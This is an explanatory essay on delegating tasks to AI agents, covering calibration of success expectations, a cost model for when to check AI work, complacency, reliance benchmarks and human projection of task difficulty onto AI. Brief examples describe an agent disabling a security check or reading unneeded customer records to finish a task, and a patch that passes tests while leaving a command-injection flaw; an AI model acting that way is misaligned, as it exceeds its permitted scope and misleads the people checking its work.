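# What people expect of an AI they delegate to, and how those expectations shape oversight

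## What is a well-calibrated expectation of AI success?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running code or sending messages. People now give such agents whole tasks, with at least a rough idea of how likely the agent is to succeed. That idea influences which tasks they hand over, how closely they check the work and when they step in. Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in autopilots and factory controllers long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

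*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with roughly this case: a developer's login service throws an error, and before she gives the bug to a coding agent, she wants to know how likely the agent is to fix it. Suppose she estimates 80%, and the agent returns a patch that passes the tests. She then has to decide whether to read the code.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI to write a patch. She is the delegator, the person who hands a task to an AI and answers for the result. Her expectation is her estimate of the probability that the AI will complete this particular task correctly, say 80%. A broken patch wouldn't by itself make that a bad estimate, since a task with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five. To find out whether her expectations are well calibrated, someone has to compare many of them with what happened.

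### Three decisions

The developer decides whether to hand over the bug, then how much to watch the agent or check its patch, and finally whether to intervene by stopping or redirecting the agent, overruling it, or taking the task back. "Oversight" covers everything she does to find and correct failures. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) divide delegation similarly, into how much control the person transfers, what they inspect afterwards, and whether they recover control. They argue for looking at all three together. Someone who hands over a lot and steps in promptly may be overseeing the AI better than someone who hands over a little and inspects nothing.

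An expected AI success rate of 65% can be a reason to keep a task or to delegate it, depending on how the worker will check the result. In the default example in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker succeeds at 75% of tasks alone and the AI succeeds at 65%. If the worker delegates everything without checking, success drops to 65%. If the worker catches half of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks by hand, success rises to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 78%, which is better than working alone. The worker would need to catch about 38% of the errors to match working alone, not counting the time and effort of checking.

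Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish delegation, where the AI's output stands without revision, from consultation, where the person asks for ideas or a draft and keeps the final decision. By their definition, accepting an inline code suggestion is delegation, and asking for itinerary ideas and then editing them is consultation. A developer who reads a patch before merging it is a borderline case. She is delegating if she will merge the patch as it is unless she finds something wrong, and consulting if she treats it as raw material for her own fix.

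### Expectation and trust

Much of the older research is about trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Several of the earlier definitions it collects treat trust as an expectation, and one calls it a subjective probability. Lee and See distinguish trust from expectation. In their account, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if time and circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, reliance is the behaviour, and an expectation belongs with the beliefs.

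An expectation has a practical advantage over a trust rating because its error can be measured. If the developer expects an 80% chance of success on each of a hundred tasks, anyone can count the successes and compare the total with 80. A rating of 4 on a five-point trust scale can't be checked this way because it doesn't correspond to a particular outcome.

A high trust rating also doesn't reliably mean that someone plans to delegate without checking. Chiatti and colleagues ran 392 trials in which 56 students in Milan saw an AI's answers to questions about videos. After each answer, the students rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do with a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it and verify, or delegate fully. They gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 217 trials, and in 172 of those (79%) they still chose to verify or reject. That figure probably overstates how much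 such people check in practice, because the choice was hypothetical and choosing to verify took no extra work.

### Scoring an expectation

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions of calibration and discrimination for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, and these apply directly to a delegator's expectations of AI success. A delegator is well calibrated if the AI succeeds at about 80% of the tasks to which they assign an 80% chance of success, and likewise for other probabilities. A delegator discriminates well if they give higher probabilities to the tasks that will succeed than to the tasks that will fail.

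The Brier score combines both in one number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. Write $x$ for the stated probability and $y$ for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score for one task is $(x-y)^2$, and the Brier score is the mean over all tasks. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. (Brier's own formula added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.)

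Under the squared gap, the delegator gains nothing by shading her estimate up or down. If the true chance of success is $p$ and she says $x$, her expected score is $(x-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second term reflects the luck in the task itself, and she can't change it. She makes the first term zero by saying $x = p$.

Two delegators predict the outcomes of the same 100 tasks, of which 80 succeed. Delegator A gives every task an 80% chance of success. Delegator B gives a 95% chance to 80 of the tasks, of which 76 succeed, and a 20% chance to the other 20, of which 4 succeed. Both are perfectly calibrated. A's Brier score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. B's is (76 × 0.0025 + 4 × 0.9025 + 4 × 0.64 + 16 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.07.

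The difference between the two delegators' mean scores comes entirely from discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues split a mean score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is zero for both delegators. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, so it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both. Discrimination is zero for A and 0.09 for B, so A's mean score is 0.16 and B's is 0.07.

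The gap looks much bigger once the delegators check some of the work. Suppose each has time to check 20 tasks, and that checking a failed task always exposes the failure (a generous assumption). A has no reason to pick one task over another, so A finds about 4 failures. B checks the 20 doubtful tasks and finds 16.

A's position is familiar in forecasting. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compares 21 prediction methods on 30 datasets. One of them, which gives the overall base rate for every case, had the best average rank for calibration and the worst for discrimination. Brier had already warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are, and he thought the most useful forecasts were generally those near the extremes.

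Calibration still matters. A third delegator, C, sorts the tasks exactly as B does but gives the 80 good ones a 99% chance of success and the 20 doubtful ones 60%. With 20 checks, C also finds 16 failures, because only the ranking matters for choosing which tasks to check first. But C is badly overconfident, expecting about 9 failures in the hundred tasks when there are 20, and so misjudges how many tasks to check or whether to delegate this kind of work at all.

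| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 80% for all 100 | 95% for 80, 20% for 20 | 99% for 80, 60% for 20 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Failures found with 20 checks | about 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures left unchecked | about 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Good work checked | about 16 | 4 | 4 |

C's problem is also easier to fix. Given a record of past tasks, C could learn to read "60%" as 20%, but relabelling A's single number cannot turn it into two. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar problem in AI estimates of whether finished patches were correct. For one model, a standard statistical correction cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the corrected estimates were rather like delegator A's, because the correction did not change how they ranked the patches. That ranking was poor. A correct patch got a higher estimate than an incorrect one about 58% of the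 time, where chance is 50% (delegator B's figure is 87.5%, counting ties as half).

Checking calibration this way requires many tasks. B's doubtful group has only 4 successes in 20 tasks, so the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to about 42%. A developer who delegates a few dozen bugs of mixed difficulty can notice if she is grossly overconfident, but she probably can't tell whether she should have said 70% instead of 80%.

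### Relying too much and too little

A delegator over-relies on an AI when she accepts work she should have rejected or fails to check work she should have checked. She under-relies on it when she rejects, redoes or needlessly checks work she should have accepted. These ideas come from what automation researchers call misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

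Delegator A trusts the AI too little on easy tasks and too much on hard ones. A's expectation of 80% success is 15 points too low for the easy tasks and 60 points too high for the hard ones, and these errors cancel in the average. About 16 of A's 20 checks go to work that was fine, while about 16 failures are among the 80 tasks A never checks. Telling A to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

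These counts rely on hindsight, which is a harsh standard. B also leaves 4 failures unchecked, but they are in a group where 95% of the work was good, and with only 20 checks available it's hard to say that B should have done anything differently. Whether leaving a task unchecked was a mistake *at the time* depends on the expectation that the evidence supported, how much effort a check takes and how much harm a failure does. It can also depend on whose priorities are used. In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers with perfectly accurate expectations may still check less than their employer would like, because the two weigh effort and failure differently. Measures of reliance handle these factors differently, which matters when interpreting their figures.

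### What counts as a failure

The discussion so far has assumed that a task either succeeds or fails and that the delegator finds out which. In practice, some failures are visible, through a failed test or an error message, while others are silent and give no outward sign. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) built this contrast into an experiment with a coding agent. Some of the agent's incorrect solutions failed the checks that came with the task, with a comment pointing to the problem. Others passed those checks but broke a less obvious requirement.

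*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical silent failure. An agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside text and then ran it, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous call in place. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. A tool that scans source code for known security problems flagged it immediately. So a failure is silent relative to the checks that somebody ran, and a better test can reveal it.

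The developer should expect an 80% chance of success before she hands a task over, and a higher one once the tests have passed, because the tests catch some of the failures. Suppose that of her 20 failures in a hundred tasks, the tests expose 12 and 8 stay silent. Then 88 patches pass and 80 of them are correct, so the right expectation for a patch that has passed is about 91%. Kaddour and colleagues define the probability of success relative to the information available at the moment of asking, so a delegator can reasonably hold one figure when deciding whether to delegate and another when deciding whether to read the patch.

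But her own records will mislead her if she never reads the patches that pass. She will log 88 successes, expect an 88% chance of success on a new task, and find that her expectation matches her log.

"Success" may also cover how the agent did the task. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that they didn't care what commands the AI was giving "as long as the end goal is achieved". Another delegator might count it as a failure if the agent fixed the login error by switching off a security check, or read customer records it didn't need, even if the final code were flawless. Lee and See list process, alongside performance and purpose, as a kind of information people base their trust in a machine on. Counting process can lower the success rate. If the agent produced 5 of the developer's 80 correct patches in ways she would have forbidden, its success rate by her standard is 75%,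 and an expectation of 80% that was perfectly calibrated for results is 5 points too high.

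## How much checking does a given expectation justify?

A simple model can show when the developer should read a patch. It combines her expectation with the effort of checking, the harm a failure would cause, and her chance of spotting a fault if she checks.

### The checking rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the AI's work is correct. A check takes $c$ minutes and, if the work is wrong, finds the failure with probability $d$. A failure takes $r$ minutes to repair if the person who delegated the work finds it, and takes up $L$ minutes if she misses it. These are minutes of working time, whoever spends them.

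Her expected cost is $(1-p)L$ if she accepts the work unchecked and $c + (1-p)[dr + (1-d)L]$ if she checks it. Checking is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,d\,(L-r) > c.$$

The left side is the chance of a failure, times the chance that the check finds it, times the minutes she saves by finding it.

Suppose $L$ = 200, $r$ = 20, $c$ = 10 and $d$ = 0.6. The left side is then 108 × (1 − p), so checking is worthwhile when $p$ is below about 0.91.

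| True $p$ | Average cost unchecked | Average cost checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 minutes | 28.4 minutes |
| 0.90 | 20 | 19.2 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 14.6 |
| 0.97 | 6 | 12.8 |

A delegator who believes the AI's work has a 0.95 chance of being correct, when the true chance is 0.80, skips the check and loses an average of 40 minutes per task instead of 28.4. One who believes the chance is 0.80 when it is 0.97 checks, and loses 12.8 minutes instead of 6. If she believes it is 0.60 when it is 0.80, the error makes no difference, because she checks either way.

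So an error in $p$ matters only if the threshold lies between the believed and true values. Near the threshold, a small error can change the decision, but the wrong decision wastes little time there (0.8 minutes at $p$ = 0.90). Large errors that cross the threshold waste the most time.

Skipping checks can be rational even when it means accepting some bad work. If the true probability of success, $p$, is 0.95, a delegator who checks none of a hundred tasks will accept about five bad pieces of work and lose about 1,000 minutes to those failures. Checking every task would take up about 1,460 minutes, counting the checks, repairs and missed failures.

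When the stakes are high, checking can be worthwhile even at a high $p$. If a missed failure would lose her 2,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile up to a $p$ of about 0.99. If it would lose her 40 minutes, checking is worthwhile only below about 0.17, so she should leave even fairly dubious work unchecked.

A check that misses most failures is worth little. If $d$ falls to 0.15, checking is worthwhile only when $p$ is below about 0.63. (Both values of $d$ are illustrations; real detection rates have to come from experiments.) At $p$ = 0.80 she should skip this check, but she still loses 40 minutes a task, so she should look for a better one.

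The delegator can apply the rule without knowing $p$ and $d$ separately, because $(1-p)d$ is the share of her checks that find a failure. With these costs, a check is worth making if that share is above 10/180, or one in 18. A lower share could mean that the AI is very good or that she is bad at spotting its mistakes, and she would need other evidence to tell which.

### Keeping the task

The developer could also fix the bug herself instead of delegating it. Suppose this would take her 35 minutes, including the expected time lost to her own mistakes, and explaining the task to the agent would take 5. With the original figures and $d$ = 0.6, she should fix the bug herself if $p$ is below about 0.78, delegate and check if $p$ is between 0.78 and 0.91, and delegate without checking if $p$ is higher.

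*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a similar result for AI reasoning. A quick check gives a probability that an answer is correct, and the best policy is to accept the answer above an upper threshold, reject it below a lower one, and run a thorough check in between. The proof assumes that the thorough check always takes the same effort and leaves no errors, conditions a human reader usually can't meet.

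If $d$ is only 0.15, the middle band disappears, and the developer should keep tasks below 0.85 and delegate those above it without checking. At $p$ = 0.84, a delegator who catches 40% of failures should do the task herself, while one who catches 45% should delegate it and check. Huang and colleagues prove that such jumps occur generally in delegation when extra checking effort brings diminishing returns and a growing burden. In their model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates, so the best share is nearly always all or nothing.

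A better AI can also make the employer worse off. Suppose a worker bears only 60 of the 200 minutes lost to a missed failure. For her, checking is worthwhile only when $p$ is below about 0.58. If the AI improves from 0.55 to 0.60, she stops checking, and the average time spent or lost per task by everyone combined, excluding the 5 minutes of explaining, rises from about 51 minutes to 80. Since her expectation was already accurate, one way to get her checking again is to make her bear more of the loss.

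Delegating some tasks saves no time even when the AI is capable, because checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. If a check took the developer 30 minutes, delegating with a check could never be faster than doing the task herself in 35. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, says that reviewing every output takes little effort when the task is extracting fields from documents, but not when the work is mostly judgement. It recommends that buyers ask whether a tool can detect its own errors and whether they can trace its citations, since these determine how much review the output needs.

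### How thorough should a check be?

So far the check has been fixed, but the developer could choose how long to spend reviewing a patch. Suppose a quick read takes 10 minutes and finds 60% of failures, and a thorough review takes 30 minutes and finds 90%. At $p$ = 0.80, the thorough review saves a net 2.4 minutes compared with no check, while the quick read saves 11.6. The extra 20 minutes of review prevent only another 10.8 minutes of losses, so she should stop at the quick read.

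*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same step-by-step comparison for chains of AI agents. In its model, a check removes errors that an agent inherits from earlier in the chain, but not those the agent adds, so even a perfect check has limited value if most errors are added after it. The developer would have this problem if she carefully approved an agent's plan but never looked at the code.

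*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking time as continuous. If the work contains a fault, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find the fault. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's failure rate is above $\kappa/(L-r)$. With $\kappa$ = 5, $L$ = 600 and $r$ = 10, this threshold is about 0.85%. At a failure rate ten times the threshold, the best checking time is about 11.5 minutes.

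A well-calibrated checker lets through faults in 0.85% of tasks whatever the AI's failure rate, as long as that rate is above the threshold for checking. Until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked, improving it saves her time but doesn't reduce the faults in the finished work. This result depends on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo finds that it doesn't hold under other plausible curves.

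Trusting the AI too much also loses the delegator more time in this model than trusting it too little. A delegator who underestimates the AI's failure rate by a factor of ten loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, while one who overestimates it by a factor of ten loses about 7 minutes.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, a Claude model that checked short financial briefs against company filings. When 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure and the reviewer's instructions gave that rate, no wrong figure got through. When the instructions gave the rate as 3% instead, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the final briefs had a wrong figure. Going by the minutes the instructions assigned to checks and errors, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but let through errors equivalent to 135 minutes. People are rarely given such figures, so the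 test is weak evidence of what they would do.

### When is monitoring complacent?

Aviation researchers use "complacency" for monitoring that slackens because the automation usually works. They have often inferred it when an operator missed a failure. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure is not enough evidence of complacency. An operator with several instruments can't watch all of them at once, so even one who checks them on the best possible schedule will miss some events. On their account, monitoring is complacent only if the operator checks less often than that schedule requires.

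Suppose an operator's duties make it best to glance at one gauge every six seconds, and a fault lights a lamp beside it for two seconds. She will miss the lamp about two times in three, even though she is checking as often as she should. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki as saying that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". A lamp that stayed on would solve the problem, while telling her to be more vigilant would only take her attention away from her other duties.

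This makes complacency much harder to demonstrate, because someone has to work out the optimum first. Bagheri and Jamieson tried to do this for a flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They applied a cost function to data from earlier experiments, in which people with constantly reliable automation had monitored it poorly. Those people's monitoring scored worse on this function, but it became more efficient over time, which is not what we would expect if they had been growing complacent.

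In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the optimal checking schedule was the same regardless of the automation's reliability. That can't be true in general, because under the checking rule a lower failure rate always makes a check less valuable. The optimum seems to depend quite heavily on the task and the losses a researcher assumes, so whether an operator is judged complacent does too.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Those operators may be negligent, or they may be rationing their attention sensibly. Similarly, people who check less as successes accumulate aren't necessarily making a mistake, because the successes may justify a higher $p$.

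### Measuring reliance against a benchmark

Researchers often judge a person's reliance on an AI by whether each answer the person accepted or rejected turned out to be right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define over-reliance as following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would in cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's.

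Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Based on the available information, the AI has an 80% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. Always following the AI gets 60 right on average. An ideal decision-maker follows it only on the first 60 and gets 76 right on average. Someone who follows it 65 times, on 50 of the first group and 15 of the second, averages 64. The best possible average when following it 65 times is 74.

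She falls 12 questions short of the ideal. She loses only 2 of them by following the AI too often, and the other 10 by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, and express each as a fraction of the 16-question gap between 60 and 76.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers thought the AI's explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI too often, but find that this lowered their performance very little, and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people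 that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering the people's judgement as well. The experiment was therefore a poor test of how well people combine their judgement with an AI's.

The main analysis probably overstates the discrimination loss because it assumes the ideal decision-maker knows how the particular questions in the experiment turned out. The researchers report that a coarser benchmark, which avoids this assumption, supports the same conclusions. The framework also leaves out the effort of paying attention. Someone who doesn't study each question closely because only a few cents are at stake will show a discrimination loss, even if she was right not to under the checking rule.

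### Where the rule needs more than $p$

A delegator rarely knows $L$, but she can work out how large it must be for checking to be worthwhile. Rearranging the rule gives $L > r + c/[(1-p)d]$. With the original values for the other parameters, checking is worthwhile at $p$ = 0.95 if a missed failure would lose her more than about 353 minutes, and at $p$ = 0.80 if it would lose her more than about 103. It is often easier to judge whether a bug would lose her more than a day's work than to estimate the loss in minutes.

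Lijo applies the same method to whole tools. In one experiment, management consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen to be hard for it. Those who also had an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo.

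Failures that share a cause are a more serious problem for the rule. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a group of nine AI workers that vote on an answer. In one scenario, each worker normally has a 20% chance of being wrong, but in a tenth of cases something misleads the whole group and the chance rises to 90%. These settings imply that a unanimous vote is wrong about 24% of the time and a five-to-four vote about 21%, so agreement is a poor reason to skip a check here.

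Which votes to check depends on whether the checker shares the group's weakness. If the checker is wrong only 2% of the time on every kind of vote, checking unanimous votes removes the most errors. If whatever misleads the group always misleads the checker too, checking a unanimous vote makes the results slightly worse, and it is better to check close votes. A developer who asks a second copy of the same model to review a patch may be in this second position, where $d$ is lowest for the failures she most needs to catch.

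The value of a check also depends on when she makes it. If an agent has already emailed a customer list to the wrong person, finding out may save nothing. In that case $r$ has risen to $L$, and the left side of the rule is zero. The same check before the agent sends the email could save a great deal. When a failure would be ruinous, average minutes are the wrong measure, because she may not be able to continue long enough for gains and losses to average out.

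Timing matters for reversible work too, because an agent builds on its own mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without error only about 60% of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places confirmation points to minimise the total expected time, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo what followed. When 48 people supervised agents in three kinds of task, they finished in 13.54% less time with the model's intermediate checks than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the intermediate checks. Checking every step also takes time and effort, and a participant in an earlier interview study said that if it came to that, "I'd rather do it myself".

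If the developer doesn't have enough attention for every check that would save more time than it takes, she should start with those that save the most time per minute of checking, which may not be those on the work she doubts most. With $d$ and $r$ as before, checking a task with $p$ = 0.60 and $L$ = 40 saves 4.8 minutes on average, while checking one with $p$ = 0.95 and $L$ = 2,000 saves 59.4 minutes, before subtracting the time each check takes.

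The rule also leaves out what a check teaches her about $p$. Suppose she believes $p$ is 0.95, is about to delegate a hundred similar tasks, and checks the first 30 anyway. If she is right, those checks waste about 138 minutes and find about one failure. If $p$ is actually 0.80, they find three or four, and if that persuades her to keep checking, each later check saves 11.6 minutes on average. So some checks are worth making even though the rule, applied one task at a time, would not justify them.

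Justifying a decision to stop checking takes longer. Lijo calculates that a delegator whose threshold is a failure rate of 0.85% must audit 352 drafts in a row without finding a fault before she can be 95% confident that the AI is below it. By the same calculation, the developer, whose threshold is about 9% and whose checks find 60% of failures, needs 53 clean checks in a row. This assumes that the 53 tasks resemble the ones she will delegate next.

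## How do people infer from one AI performance to the next?

The developer will rarely have 53 checked tasks that all resemble her next one. More often, she has watched the agent do a few different tasks, some well and some badly, and must guess from those how it will handle the login bug. People constantly make such guesses about each other, usually taking into account how hard each task was. If a colleague solves a difficult integral, we assume he can do long division.

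In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for humans, which the paper calls human projection. This misleads people when the tasks that are hard for an AI differ from those that are hard for humans.

### The ability model

A person judging an agent thinks of it as having some ability, $\theta$, and of the task as having some difficulty, $\delta$. She expects the chance of success, $p(\theta,\delta)$, to rise with ability and fall with difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux also make an assumption that is standard in scoring school tests: the ratio of a strong agent's chance of success to a weak agent's is largest on hard tasks, and the ratio of the weak agent's chance of failure to the strong agent's is largest on easy ones. She therefore takes success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability and failure on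 an easy task as strong evidence of low ability.

Suppose the developer thinks a new agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. She believes a strong agent solves 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. She wants to delegate a task of medium difficulty, which she thinks a strong agent has a 90% chance of solving and a weak one 50%. Before she sees the agent's first result, she therefore puts its chance of success at 70%.

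| What she sees | Probability that the agent is strong | Expectation for the middling task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 70% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 72% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 80% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 63% |
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 54% |

There is nothing wrong with this reasoning if she has the difficulties right. Projection is a mistake about the difficulties. Write $\delta^H$ for how hard a task is for people and $\delta^A$ for how hard it is for the AI. In the model, the person judging uses

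$$\tilde\delta^A = \lambda\,\delta^H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^A,$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). Her error is $\lambda(\delta^H-\delta^A)$, so it disappears if the two difficulties are the same.

Dreyfuss and Raux don't take a position on whether projection is irrational. Someone who knows little about how an AI works needs some basis for predicting what it can do, and other people are the obvious comparison. People also project when they judge each other. In one of Dreyfuss and Raux's examples, a listener takes a non-native speaker's basic grammar mistakes as a sign of poor education, because the same mistakes would suggest that in a native speaker.

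### Predicting ChatGPT's maths results

To test for projection, the researchers measured how difficult people found 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. They defined each problem's difficulty as the share of adults, recruited online, who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave ChatGPT 3.5 each problem once. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

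Next, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's results and another 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. Each participant tried to solve ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT (or the other person) had got each one right, with small payments for accuracy. Neither group knew about the other.

On average, people expected ChatGPT to succeed 80% of the time, which was almost exactly right. But their expectations fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's success rate barely changed, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. A delegator who checked only the 20% of problems that people find hardest would have found about 20% of ChatGPT's failures, no more than by checking the same number at random.

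As problems got harder, participants' expectations of ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as their expectations of people. Participants may project human difficulty onto ChatGPT only partly, or they may just think ChatGPT is good at maths. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, expectations of people fell almost as slowly as expectations of ChatGPT. The data are therefore compatible with people judging ChatGPT as they would judge a very good human test-taker.

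The experiment then tested how people revise their expectations. Participants said how well they expected the agent to do on a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and answered again. For the AI, the regression estimates imply that a success on a problem 87% of people fail raised expectations by about 13 points more than a success on one that 7% fail. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. So the evidence that people give extra weight to hard successes is stronger here than the evidence that they give extra weight to easy failures. One possible reason is that participants were revising their expectations for a hard problem, and a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant.

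Other research also finds that failures on easy tasks lower people's estimates of how reliable a system is. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) summarises work by Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that people thought a predictive model less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy" than on ones described as "difficult" or "impossible". *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues as showing that people underestimate the reliability of a detector that misses something they can easily see.

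### All or nothing

Projection also affects which tasks people give to an AI after long experience with it. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully ends up giving the AI either every task or none, rather than only the tasks it is better at.

The figures from their delegation experiment show why. People solved 78% of one set of maths problems (the "blue" ones) and 23% of another (the "green" ones). The AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the AI the green problems and people the blue ones. Suppose a manager starts with that policy. She sees the AI solve 66% of the green problems, compared with 23% for people, and infers that it is far more able than they are. If she thinks of ability as a single number and uses the logistic curve common in test scoring, she should expect the AI to solve about 96% of the blue problems, so she hands those over too.

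The AI then solves a disappointing 66% of the blue problems, but she still has to explain both results with one ability level. The best fit implies that the AI solves 90% of blue problems and 42% of green ones, both above the human rates. Her expectation is 24 points too high for blue and 24 too low for green. These errors cancel, so the AI's overall success rate matches her expectation. More data won't correct the errors as long as she assumes a single ability.

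If she starts by giving the AI only blue problems, the same reasoning leads her to reject it. She sees it solve 66% where people solve 78%, concludes that it is less able than people, and expects it to solve about 14% of the green problems. She stops using it, so she sees nothing more that could change her mind. This second mistake is worse than the first in this example. On ten problems of each colour, the best policy yields 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from giving everything to the AI and 10.1 from giving everything to people.

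Dreyfuss and Raux also extend the model to an AI that improves over time. In this extension, people who project adopt the AI too late, and then also use it for tasks that humans still do better.

### A name and a logo

In the experiment, participants made 60 delegation decisions, 30 for each colour. After each decision, they saw whether the person or AI they had picked succeeded. They then made a final choice for ten problems of each colour. For one group, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo, text that appeared as if someone were typing it, and instructions that described Morgan as doing things. For the other group, the AI was called a "black box", and the instructions avoided describing it in human terms.

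| | "Morgan" (59 people) | "Black box" (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI both colours (over-adoption) | 34% | 15% |
| Gave the AI only the green problems (best choice) | 55% | 73% |

Even in the Morgan group, more than half made the choice that the theorem rules out. So most people apparently don't project fully, or they stop doing so after enough feedback. The theorem is better read as describing the direction in which projection influences people's choices than as predicting what a typical user will do.

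The samples are small. An earlier run with 309 people found the same drop in over-adoption, but no increase in how often participants made the best choice. The researchers concluded that participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" and ran the experiment again. The explanation is reasonable, but they reached it after seeing the data.

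The black-box framing also made people expect less of the AI in general, which by itself could reduce over-adoption. After controlling for people's initial expectations, a difference of about 20 percentage points remained. I think the relationship between expectations for the two colours is more telling. In the Morgan group, people who thought the AI was good at one colour tended to think it was good at the other, but in the black-box group this link had disappeared by the end. The design can't separate the influence of the name from that of the logo, the typing effect or the wording.

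Presenting an AI as human-like may change what people think it is without much changing how far they rely on it for facts. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), messages that described language models as companions made people more inclined to credit them with mental capacities, but had relatively little effect on reliance on the models for factual information. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites older work in which people applied social habits to computers that they knew were not human. That suggests removing a name and a logo would weaken projection without eliminating it.

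### Strange mistakes

People can project more than difficulty. If a parent asks which car seat brand to buy, advice on where in the car to install one is useless but understandable. A comparison of baby food brands is just as useless but a good deal stranger, and it would be much more worrying from a human adviser.

Both answers came from Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have vetted, so it typically fails by giving a good answer to the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations in which both answers were about equally useless, but parents rated one mistake as much less likely to come from a reasonable human. They showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones, and varied only whether the useless ones were understandable or strange.

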